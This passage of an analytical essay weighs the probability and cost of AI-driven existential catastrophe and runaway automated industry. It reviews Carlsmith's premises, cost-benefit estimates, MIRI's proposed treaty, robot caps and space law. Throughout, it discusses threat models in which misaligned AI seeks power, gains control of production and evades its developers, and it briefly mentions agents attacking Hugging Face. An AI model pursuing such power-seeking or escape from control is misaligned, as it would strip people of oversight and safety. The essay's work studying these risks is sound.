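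Christiano's argument is a good reply to anyone who is nearly certain that everyone would die. It is a much weaker reason to expect a good life afterwards, because an AI's motive to keep people alive could be far too weak to make it give them what they want.

### Survival without a say

Bostrom's definition of an existential disaster includes events that permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, so it covers disempowerment as well as extinction. Disempowered people would live on but could no longer decide what happens to them or to anything beyond the space an AI allows them. For example, ten billion people might live comfortably on a protected Earth, but neither they nor their descendants could choose a different future.

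Many writers count extinction and survival under an AI that no one could remove together because both are permanent. Survivors of an ordinary disaster can rebuild and correct their mistakes, but a mistake in such an AI's goals would last as long as the AI did. Greenblatt thinks extinction is fairly unlikely but still expects that a takeover would probably make the future much worse. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares said he was mostly concerned with making the future of the whole universe wonderful, and that whether people ended up dead or in an alien zoo mattered little by comparison.

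Shulman objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. A writer who mainly fears losing the galaxies but tells people they will almost certainly die may win their support for a reason he has not properly checked. Soares denied misleading anyone and said that nearly every future he could foresee after a takeover involved something he would plainly call death.

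Shulman is right that the two outcomes need separate names and separate probabilities. Even if both count as existential disasters, a parent deciding how worried to be has good reason to care whether Earth would be protected or dead. By the same definition, losing control for fifty years and then regaining it would not be an existential disaster, though the people living through those years might have no way to tell whether the loss was permanent.

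## How much weight the risk deserves in public decisions

Governments routinely spend money to guard against disasters that may never happen, such as a reactor meltdown. To decide how much to spend, officials ask how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how much a remedy would reduce the risk. The likelihood of runaway resource acquisition by AI is especially hard to estimate because there are no past cases.

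### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's well-known report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimates the probability of the danger by dividing it into six premises about the period up to 2070. It gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at some important tasks | 65% |
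| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power against people's wishes than one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith assigned to his premises gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. His 65 percent for the first premise looks low after the mathematical proofs of 2026, and changing it to 95 percent would by itself raise the product to 7.5 percent.

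Carlsmith's chain of six premises covers many ways misaligned AI could take power from people, including some that need no new factories. He would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for ways that do not fit all six premises. Runaway industry under a misaligned AI is only one of these ways, so it should be less likely than the total.

### Two estimates for runaway industry

The next table applies the same method to the eight premises of the runaway argument, over the rest of this century. It gives illustrative figures for two readers, one inclined to take precautions and one sceptical. Again, each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true.

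| Premise | Cautious | Sceptical | Cautious ÷ sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system has an open-ended goal | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| The goal gives it a motive to acquire resources | 95% | 70% | 1.4 |
| AI far exceeds human ability | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| The system gains control of production | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Industry replicates fast | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| There is enough energy | 95% | 90% | 1.1 |
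| People do not resist effectively | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| The side effects kill most people | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| **All eight** | **5.2%** | **0.008%** | **660** |

The premise about the goal contributes more to the gap than any other. If the sceptic accepted the cautious figure for the goal alone, the sceptical result would rise to 0.08 percent. Accepting the cautious figures for both replication and energy instead would raise it only to 0.013 percent.

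Other numbers would give a different gap, but the assumption about the system's goal probably matters most. Engineers can use records of real factories and solar panels to argue about replication and energy. No experiment has yet shown whether a very capable system would keep accumulating resources for years, so reasonable people can differ on this by a factor of ten or more.

### Why long chains mislead

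Yudkowsky and others have warned that a long chain of premises tends to make a conclusion look too unlikely. Carlsmith lists several reasons for this. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the estimate for the conclusion. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false. And people find it hard to imagine how much their views would change if the early premises came true.

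The last of these can have a very large effect. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the cautious column is right and a 90 percent chance that the sceptical one is. The overall probability is

0.1 × 5.2% + 0.9 × 0.008% ≈ 0.53%

Averaging the two columns premise by premise and then multiplying the averages would instead give 0.028 percent, about 19 times lower. This method is wrong because each premise that came true would be evidence for the cautious column, and the averages leave this out.

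Carlsmith tried to guard against such errors by restating his argument with only three premises, which again gave about 5 percent. This is a weak check, since he deliberately kept his figures consistent. He also points out that when an argument has few premises, people can overlook how many things have to happen.

Others make the opposite complaint, that the numbers look scientific but are only guesses. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data support the extinction percentages that people in the AI industry quote, and that the figures lend authority to an otherwise wild claim. Carlsmith's result rose to about 40 percent when he used the high end of his range for each premise. He also worried that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it. Kraus makes a similar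 complaint about confidence in the other direction, citing Yudkowsky, who told a journalist that he had a 99.5 percent chance of dying because of AI.

Carlsmith replies that a number is still better than "significant risk", because other people can see exactly where they disagree with it. That is a good reason to write down the premises, but it hardly justifies a government treating 5 percent and 8 percent as different findings.

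### What researchers and forecasters expect

The most widely quoted survey, from 2023, reached 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the survey's finding that 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything.

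The estimates depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a similar question, and the mean answer was 50.5 percent. People who attend a talk on AI risk are probably more worried than most. Surveys of AI researchers may have the opposite bias, since people who expect a field to do harm are less likely to join it.

More recent evidence suggests growing concern, though most of it is individual statements and opinions about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. That month Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible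 loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI, which range from 10 percent to 99.9 percent. It warns that the estimates are hard to compare because some have no time limit and "doom" can mean extinction to one person and disempowerment to another. None of the estimates is specifically about runaway industry.

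Experts have no track record on this question, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, and their answers change substantially with the wording. On a related question, a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI only a 30 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and AI solved one about a year later. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in AI's ability, but it doesn't show how dangerous that ability will be.

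### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Officials already have a method for valuing small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use similar figures for rules on road safety and pollution.

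Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies it to AI:

$10 million × 1% = $100,000

Removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year. This estimate doesn't include any value for future generations. For comparison, Jones calculates that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

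The right amount to spend also depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody knows. In his central case, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk that spending a full year's national output would cut by a quarter, and that no amount of spending could cut by more than half. The best policy in his model is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for a decade. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead, the best policy would be to spend nothing. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different inputs. The best share was at least 1 percent of output in 65 percent of them and zero in 33 percent, mostly those where the risk was very small or hard to reduce.

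In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and assume that spending $400 billion on the package would lower the probability of one over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Even valuing each life at a low $7 million and discounting at a steep 7 percent a year for ten years, they put the benefit at $646 billion.

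Their assumption about how much spending reduces risk is much more optimistic than Jones's. In his central case, the first dollars spent reduce risk by only about a twentieth as much. Most of the $400 billion would go to preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion to AI, so the result for the whole package does not show that the AI part is worthwhile.

On the same strict assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by about 1 in 65,000. If a tenth of this century's risk from runaway industry falls in the next ten years, the risk for the decade is about 1 in 127,000 on the sceptical figures, so even removing all of it would not justify the money. For a reader who gives the cautious column a 10 percent chance of being right, removing 3 percent of the decade's risk would be enough. A sceptic therefore needs to be very sure of the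 sceptical figures to oppose spending on this scale, at least if the money reduces the risk at all.

AI companies have too little reason to pay to reduce the risk themselves, because they keep the profits from a new system while everyone shares the danger. Shulman and Thornley add that if several companies judge the same danger, the one that most underestimates it is the most likely to go ahead, even if their judgements are right on average.

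Ordinary economics can also favour taking risks. In slides on the benefits and dangers of AI, Jones (2025) considers AI that would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. People whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their income would accept a 33 percent chance of death, while people who gain less from extra income would accept 2 percent or less. If AI also halved ordinary death rates, even the second group would accept about 25 percent, because AI could save them from dying of other causes, such as cancer. This is a serious argument against long delays, but it matters much less for safety work that causes no delay.

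### Astronomical stakes

Counting future people makes the case for safety far stronger. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, the total would be 10²³, and every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

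Bostrom concludes that safety should take priority over speed, although this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1 percent of a billion years is ten million years. Raising the chance of a good future by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who cares only about people alive now would have to weigh safety against speed, because those people could die of old age during a delay.

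For runaway AI, the argument also has to assume that a future full of machines would have little value. The machines would use the stars that people might have settled, but if they were conscious and lived well, their future might have a great deal of value, and the loss would be smaller. Carlsmith doubts that this would happen by default, and would want people to choose such a future deliberately.

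Discounting future lives removes nearly all of the astronomical value. At 3 percent a year, a life saved a thousand years from now counts for about one seven-trillionth of a life saved today. Bostrom writes that his conclusion can survive some discounting, but a constant rate would have to be tiny. Even at 0.1 percent a year, 10²³ lives a million years from now count for practically nothing. Many philosophers reply that a death is just as bad whenever it happens. That seems right ethically, but a government that adopted this view would have to change how it judges every other long-term project.

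Very small probabilities are hard to handle when the stakes are very large. Suppose a stranger asks for $5 and promises that it will save 10²³ lives. If there is one chance in 10²⁰ that the promise is true, the payment saves a thousand lives on average, so it seems worthwhile. But anyone can exploit a person who reasons this way by making up a large enough number. Estimates of AI risk are usually far higher than one in 10²⁰, but a particular grant or law may change that risk only by a tiny amount.

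Shulman and Thornley object that acting on the argument would require too much of a democracy. The argument would justify cutting pensions, medical care and parks for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, and voters would soon remove any government that tried. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and argue that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

It is also not always clear which actions help. Safety research might make AI more useful and so speed up its development, and a pause in one country might give the lead to a less careful one. If a policy has a 51 percent chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 49 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, its average benefit is only a fiftieth of what it would be if the policy were certain to work. That fiftieth would still outweigh almost everything else if the stakes are astronomical, but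 in an ordinary budget it may not cover the policy's cost.

### The case for institutions and resilience

A government could take AI very seriously and still give this risk low priority. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may find new medicines much faster, but clinical trials still take years.

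The same reasoning applies strongly to runaway industry. An AI that can design a steelworks still needs land, permits, a grid connection, suppliers and somebody to pay for it, and people can notice and object at each of these points. Kapoor and colleagues also find a growing gap between tasks a computer can check and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

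They call resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so making a few companies' models safe would leave people exposed to harm from the others. Resilience can help against a hostile AI, a careless company or a criminal. A government can also build it without knowing any AI's goals or choosing between risk estimates of 5 percent and 0.008 percent.

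Other critics think catastrophic scenarios harm the debate. Farrell and Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), call it a scandal that a science-fiction dream of the 1990s still shapes the debate. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the worry that such scenarios draw attention and regulation away from the risks AI already poses in discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

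That worry is strongest when distant and present dangers compete for the same few officials or the same hours of parliamentary time. It is weaker when applied to spending, because $10 billion over a decade is a very small part of the American budget. Some work also addresses both kinds of danger. Inspectors who can find out what a company's AI does are useful whether it is discriminating against job applicants or hiding a plan.

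The most direct reply to the case for resilience is that nobody recovers from extinction, as Imagining the Digital Future's essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) points out. But resilience could also make extinction less likely, because a country whose farms and power stations can run without AI can switch the AI off without losing its food and electricity.

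Slow institutions are a harder problem for Kapoor and colleagues, because slowness delays the response as well as the harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's events happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Competition could also remove the obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues rely on, if governments began to think that permits and inspections help their rivals.

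Their view is convincing for the next few years, when expansion would still depend on many people's consent, but less so once companies have automated most of industry. A policymaker who accepts it should therefore closely track how fast that automation is happening.

### Measuring energy, machines and land

Officials can count robots, power stations and square kilometres of industrial land, and estimate how quickly each is doubling, without settling what an AI's goals are. This is the main practical advantage of thinking about the risk in physical terms.

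These measurements show how much time is left to act. Suppose there is some limit that industry must not exceed, and that a government needs several years to agree on a response and enforce it. If growth continues in the meantime, the government has to start when industry has reached this share of the limit:

share = 2^(−response time ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time of industry | Response takes 1 year | Response takes 5 years |
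|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 98% | 89% |
| 2 years | 71% | 18% |
| 1 year | 50% | 3% |
| 4 months | 13% | 0.003% |

With ordinary growth, a government can wait until the problem is obvious, but if growth doubles the problem every year and a response takes five years, the government has to act when the problem is at 3 percent of the harmful level. If that level is the amount of waste heat that would eventually warm the Earth by 6 °C, the government has to act when waste heat has caused only about 0.2 °C of warming, which would be hard to distinguish from warming with other causes.

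Societies have responded slowly to some risks and effectively to others. Carlsmith notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, that governments began to discuss it at a high level in the late 1960s, and that the problem is still unsolved. But nuclear accidents led several countries to build far fewer reactors, and people have so far refrained from cloning humans. Carlsmith also doubts that early incidents of AI misbehaviour will be enough of a warning, because people can recognise a problem without solving it and some developers might carry on anyway.

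Physical measurements have a different weakness. They don't show a system's goals, which are the largest single source of disagreement between cautious and sceptical estimates. But growth rates can show a change in industry long before totals do. If automated factories went from using 0.01 percent of a country's electricity to 0.08 percent in three years, few people would notice. If their use kept growing at that rate, about ten years later they would use as much electricity as the whole country does now.

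## Policies proposed for each stage

A government that saw automated factories double their electricity use every year would need legal power to intervene. As of December 2026, hardly any government has laws written for that purpose. New AI laws cover the companies that develop models, ordinary planning and safety rules cover factories, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty covers space. Researchers have proposed much stronger measures, most of which would prevent one particular stage of runaway resource acquisition.

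### Limits on training and research

The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. It would halt progress toward AI far more capable than people, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead, because neither could achieve much alone. MIRI estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

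The treaty would regulate training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval, and inspectors would watch.
- Below 10²², anyone could train a model freely.

The ban would begin just below the scale of some models already public, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

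Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips, since leading developers need thousands of specialized ones and few companies can make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would take two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one.

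That margin would shrink if research continued. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. After five more years at that rate, six days of training on the same 16 chips could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ operations today. MIRI would therefore also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes training harder to monitor.

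A research ban is harder to check than a chip limit. MIRI suggests interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, and thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. MIRI's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that researchers need chips to test their ideas. But it predicts that AI will automate much of the research, which would make interviews much less informative.

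No country has adopted the treaty, and MIRI accepts that the political will for it doesn't exist. MIRI proposes starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages. Even the full version would leave existing chips in place, so a country that withdrew could resume training quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the delay to a decade or more, but fewer governments would agree to it.

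*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, recommends a delay instead. In its scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. AI would keep getting better until about 2035, when it would match top experts at almost every task, and would then nearly stop improving while safety research caught up.

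Plan A's main technical weakness is that it lets the world's stock of chips keep growing. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review on LessWrong, quotes Tom Davidson's warning that the extra chips would be "dry tinder", because if the deal broke down, the race that followed would be faster than if there had been no deal. The reviewer replies that people would also know more about aligning AI by then. Both points seem right, so the benefit of the delay depends on how much safety research achieves during it.

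Any limit on a few leading companies also has to account for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies, so a limit has to take effect before training.

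### AI laws in December 2026

No law imposes a limit like MIRI's. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, give them 72 hours to report an incident, and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect the same month. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first American state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

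California's law includes a model evading its developer's control in its list of catastrophic risks, and it makes loss of control a reportable incident if someone dies or is injured. New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely. The binding articles of the European Union's AI Act refer more broadly to "systemic risk", but its introductory text mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves or train other models. A voluntary code of practice under the Act names loss of control as a risk that companies should assess.

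These definitions can matter in practice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July injured nobody, so the attack might not meet California's definition of loss of control. OpenAI reported the attack to the European AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. It also mentions assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events.

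The EU has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company could do dangerous things with a model it never sells, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers internal testing.

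These laws mostly produce information by requiring companies to describe, test and report. That information could help reveal that a system has an open-ended goal, but the American laws set no limit on how capable the system may become. Governments can also use older powers in an emergency. Binder mentions that the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of its hacking ability.

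### Counting and capping robots

Plan A has the most detailed proposal for controlling physical production. Countries in its agreement would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, where inspectors would monitor factories much as they monitor data centres. Each country's production of robots and computing power could grow no more than fourfold a year. Companies would trade permits, as they do under some pollution limits.

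In the scenario, the United States caps the number of robots at 80 million in 2032, and a permit costs about $200,000, nearly seven times the $30,000 that Binder assumes for the robot itself. All 80 million permits would be worth $16 trillion, roughly enough to pay every American the $45,000 dividend that Plan A includes for that year. Voters who received such a dividend would have a reason to support the system, but also to ask for a higher cap.

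The cap is much looser than it sounds, since fourfold growth a year means doubling every six months. Even with the restrictions, American output in the scenario grows by a little over 80 percent a year from 2033, doubling every 14 months, which is about the rate Binder calculated for existing production methods at wartime hours. According to a footnote quoted by a reader beneath the AI Futures Project announcement, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. If energy use grew in proportion and all of it added heat to the planet, the waste heat would eventually warm the Earth by about 2.4 °C. A plan meant to slow AI could therefore still bring industry close to dangerous limits by 2040, and would need a separate limit on heat because existing climate treaties restrict greenhouse gases, not heat.

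The LessWrong reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead, while a limit based on how many robots each country already has would preserve it. Negotiators would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. A self-driving excavator probably should, but a washing machine is a less clear case. The reviewer suggests leaving the cap out of the main agreement and adding it a year or two later, though he also expects political pressure over lost jobs before 2032, when Plan A's cap begins.

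Existing zones mostly have the opposite purpose. In December 2025, Shenzhen officials announced a plan for China's first "robot-friendly demonstration zone", according to Shenzhen Government Online. Such a zone could still make monitoring easier, since it gathers robots in one place and involves local officials from the start.

Governments could begin counting without setting any cap. They already collect data on factories and electricity use, and could require companies to report how many machines work under AI direction, how much power they use and how many people could run the plant if the AI stopped. Cotra's proposed map of the AI supply chain would serve the same purpose. No law requires such reports yet, and companies would probably object to revealing how they produce things. A larger weakness is that counting has no effect unless somebody has the power to act on the results.

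### Licences for machines that copy themselves

A government could require human approval before anyone built a factory able to copy itself. In 2000, Freitas proposed a stricter policy for microscopic machines, an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that could forage for themselves. No government adopted the moratorium, which would have allowed computer simulations to continue. Freitas also called for satellites to watch the whole Earth for unusual heat and for a long research programme on defences.

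Freitas pointed to a safer design called the broadcast architecture, in which machines carry no complete plan of themselves and build only on instructions from a central transmitter. They stop copying themselves when the transmissions stop. Depending on outside suppliers for chips could provide a similar safeguard for a large factory. At 96 percent closure, the suppliers of the missing 4 percent could stop its growth. These safeguards work only while people control the transmitter or the suppliers, and a company that wanted to grow faster would try to remove them.

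The factories that should need a licence are also hard to define. If replication is spread across many factories, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, a rule about self-copying factories could miss all of them. Licensing any group of factories that can expand with very little human labour would be better, even though regulators would then have to study whole supply chains.

Biologists have recently shown that scientists can agree to avoid a dangerous replicator before anyone makes it. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite versions. Immune systems and natural predators might not recognise them, so they could spread widely and cause lethal infections. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024), 38 scientists, including some who had worked toward creating mirror cells, called for such research to stop unless new evidence showed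 it was safe. They asked funders not to support it.

The campaign is encouraging because it began before the technology existed and its supporters included the people best placed to build it. But it relies largely on voluntary restraint. Mirror bacteria would also bring little profit, and researchers can pursue many medical uses of mirror molecules without making a living cell. Automated factories would be enormously profitable from the start, so their builders have far less reason to stop.

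### Space law and its gaps

*Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, a summary for lawyers, calls the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 the cornerstone of space law. Two of its rules matter most for runaway industry. Countries may not appropriate the Moon, planets or any other part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or by occupation. Each government is also responsible for what its companies do in space, and must authorise and continue to supervise those activities.

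A company therefore couldn't legally launch a self-copying factory without some government's approval. But that government might own the company or want the factory. The treaty has no inspectors and no court with automatic power to stop a violation, and a country can leave a year after giving notice.

Countries also disagree about whether mining counts as appropriation. A 2015 US law lets citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids and other celestial bodies, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Under the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles, extraction isn't inherently appropriation. By that reasoning, a company could own every tonne it removed from Mercury without claiming the planet. The 1979 Moon Agreement would place the Moon's resources under international rules, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

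Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, also object that the treaty gives peaceful scientific exploration no priority over other uses. Each party owes the others only "due regard", which is a weak rule for deciding between an observatory and a Dyson swarm.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to settle the rules before anyone can expand into space on a large scale. They compare space to land on Earth. Russia increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons, and still benefits from that land. A country that reached the asteroids first might gain a similar advantage without fighting anyone. If international law clearly prohibited any country from seizing space resources for itself alone, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could.

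*How to make the future better* suggests delaying large-scale mining and settlement by banning ownership of some kinds or amounts of resources, or by requiring approval from many countries first. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes interpreting the existing treaty to also cover grabs that a country makes without declaring a claim. That would be quicker than negotiating a new treaty, though the countries best able to expand would have the most reason to reject the interpretation. The same essay notes that Intelsat, an international satellite organization, began under temporary agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

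*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) gives another reason why timing matters. Some agreements work like insurance, which has to be bought before the loss occurs. Suppose two countries are equally likely to dominate space, and each values resources by their square root, so that extra resources matter less and less. A guaranteed half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, to each country, while an even chance of getting everything is worth only 0.5, so both should agree to share. Once one of them is clearly winning, it has nothing to gain from the deal and might break one it had already made.

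Enforcing rules between stars would be harder still, because news of a violation in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting a superintelligent AI on every probe that leaves the Solar System. Each AI would stop settlers from seizing other people's resources, creating suffering on an astronomical scale or endangering the whole universe, and would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. The rules might be very hard to change, and a fault shared by all the copies could affect every settlement. The essay tentatively opposes the plan unless there are strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only those narrow rules. Such guarantees would require solving most of the alignment problem beforehand, so the plan could help govern expansion but would not protect against a misaligned system that expands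 first.

### Growth as a reward for breaking ranks

All these measures face Binder's objection that some country would always allow automated industry, because growth brings wealth and weapons. He calculates that if industry doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. It would need no workers to make its weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them, so even a small country could become a great military power. Davidson and MacAskill discuss why twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance.

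MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that if caution slows growth, the least cautious countries will gain influence by ending up with the largest share of the world economy, and others may relax their own rules to keep up. A country that expects to fall behind may start a war while it still has a chance of winning.

Binder's argument is strongest against a complete and permanent ban, under which a country would gain the most by cheating. An agreement that lets everyone become much richer, only more slowly, gives members more to lose. It still needs a way to catch cheats early. If the agreement allows industry to double every two years and one country secretly doubles its industry every year, that country will have 1.4 times as much industry as a compliant country after one year and four times as much after four years.

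For AI itself, early detection looks feasible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports Plan A's estimate that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. Each country would regulate its own companies and let the other countries check that it was doing so. Home computers are a possible loophole, but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a secret project would need 5 to 10 percent of all the computers in the world, which no government could gather unnoticed. If an industrial explosion put production of home computers on course to double, Plan A would cap production, redesign the chips so they couldn't train AI, or both.

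Plan A also tries to make cheating pointless. Rivals would hold switches that could disable chips made after the deal, or each side would build its new data centres in a third country where the other could destroy them without starting a world war. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Building abroad could work for data centres, but a country seems very unlikely to put most of its factories where a rival could destroy them.

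Factories are easier to detect than software, but their purpose is harder to judge. A satellite can show that a plant exists, but not whether its robots are making houses, weapons or more robots, and a software update could change what they make overnight. Inspectors would need to track what the robots make as well as how many there are. Better technology might help. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems could enforce treaties between countries that don't trust each other, and Plan A relies heavily on reliable lie detection, which becomes available for AI only in 2037 in its scenario. An agreement would have to survive for years before it could use these tools.

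Reaching an agreement may be harder than verifying it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a joint system with China is the "linchpin" of Plan A, and the scenario assumes that a series of alarming events will persuade the American government to seek one. The LessWrong review compares this with the late 1940s, when a proposal for international control of atomic energy failed but, in the reviewer's opinion, was not hopelessly far from success. Limits on nuclear weapons took decades longer. In July 2026, 29 countries agreed to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The founders include Russia, Brazil and 12 Asian countries, but not the United States, so the organization can't provide the agreement that MIRI and the AI Futures Project have in mind.

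### Who would control the controls

Strong controls could prevent one disaster but cause another. An office that decided who could own robots would also decide who became rich. A government that knew the location of every chip and interviewed every AI researcher could use the same system against its opponents. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry especially about automated armies and police that never refuse an order, because even dictators now depend on supporters who might abandon them. If major powers created a world government to manage rapid growth, AI could help keep its constitution in force for an extremely long time, even if people came to regret it.

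MIRI admits that its treaty could help authoritarian governments, but expects the present race to be worse. If a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. MIRI suggests keeping the treaty's new powers narrow and sharing them among several countries. Plan A would spread power more widely by having companies publish their AI research, so that developers in many countries reach similar abilities. Publishing would also remove much of their reason to race, but it would help any secret project that inspectors missed. One reader of the announcement thinks governments would take over the AI companies, and says the scenario leaves this possibility out.

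Inspectors can enforce limits on physical production by counting the robots in a factory, without reading anyone's email, whereas a ban on research requires some surveillance of what people think and write. If limits on factories and chips gave enough protection by themselves, the power to enforce them would be less dangerous to create than the power to ban research. MIRI's figures suggest that chip limits alone would fail within several years, but inspectors could still count robots, which would remain large physical objects however good the software became.

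### Warning signs and responses

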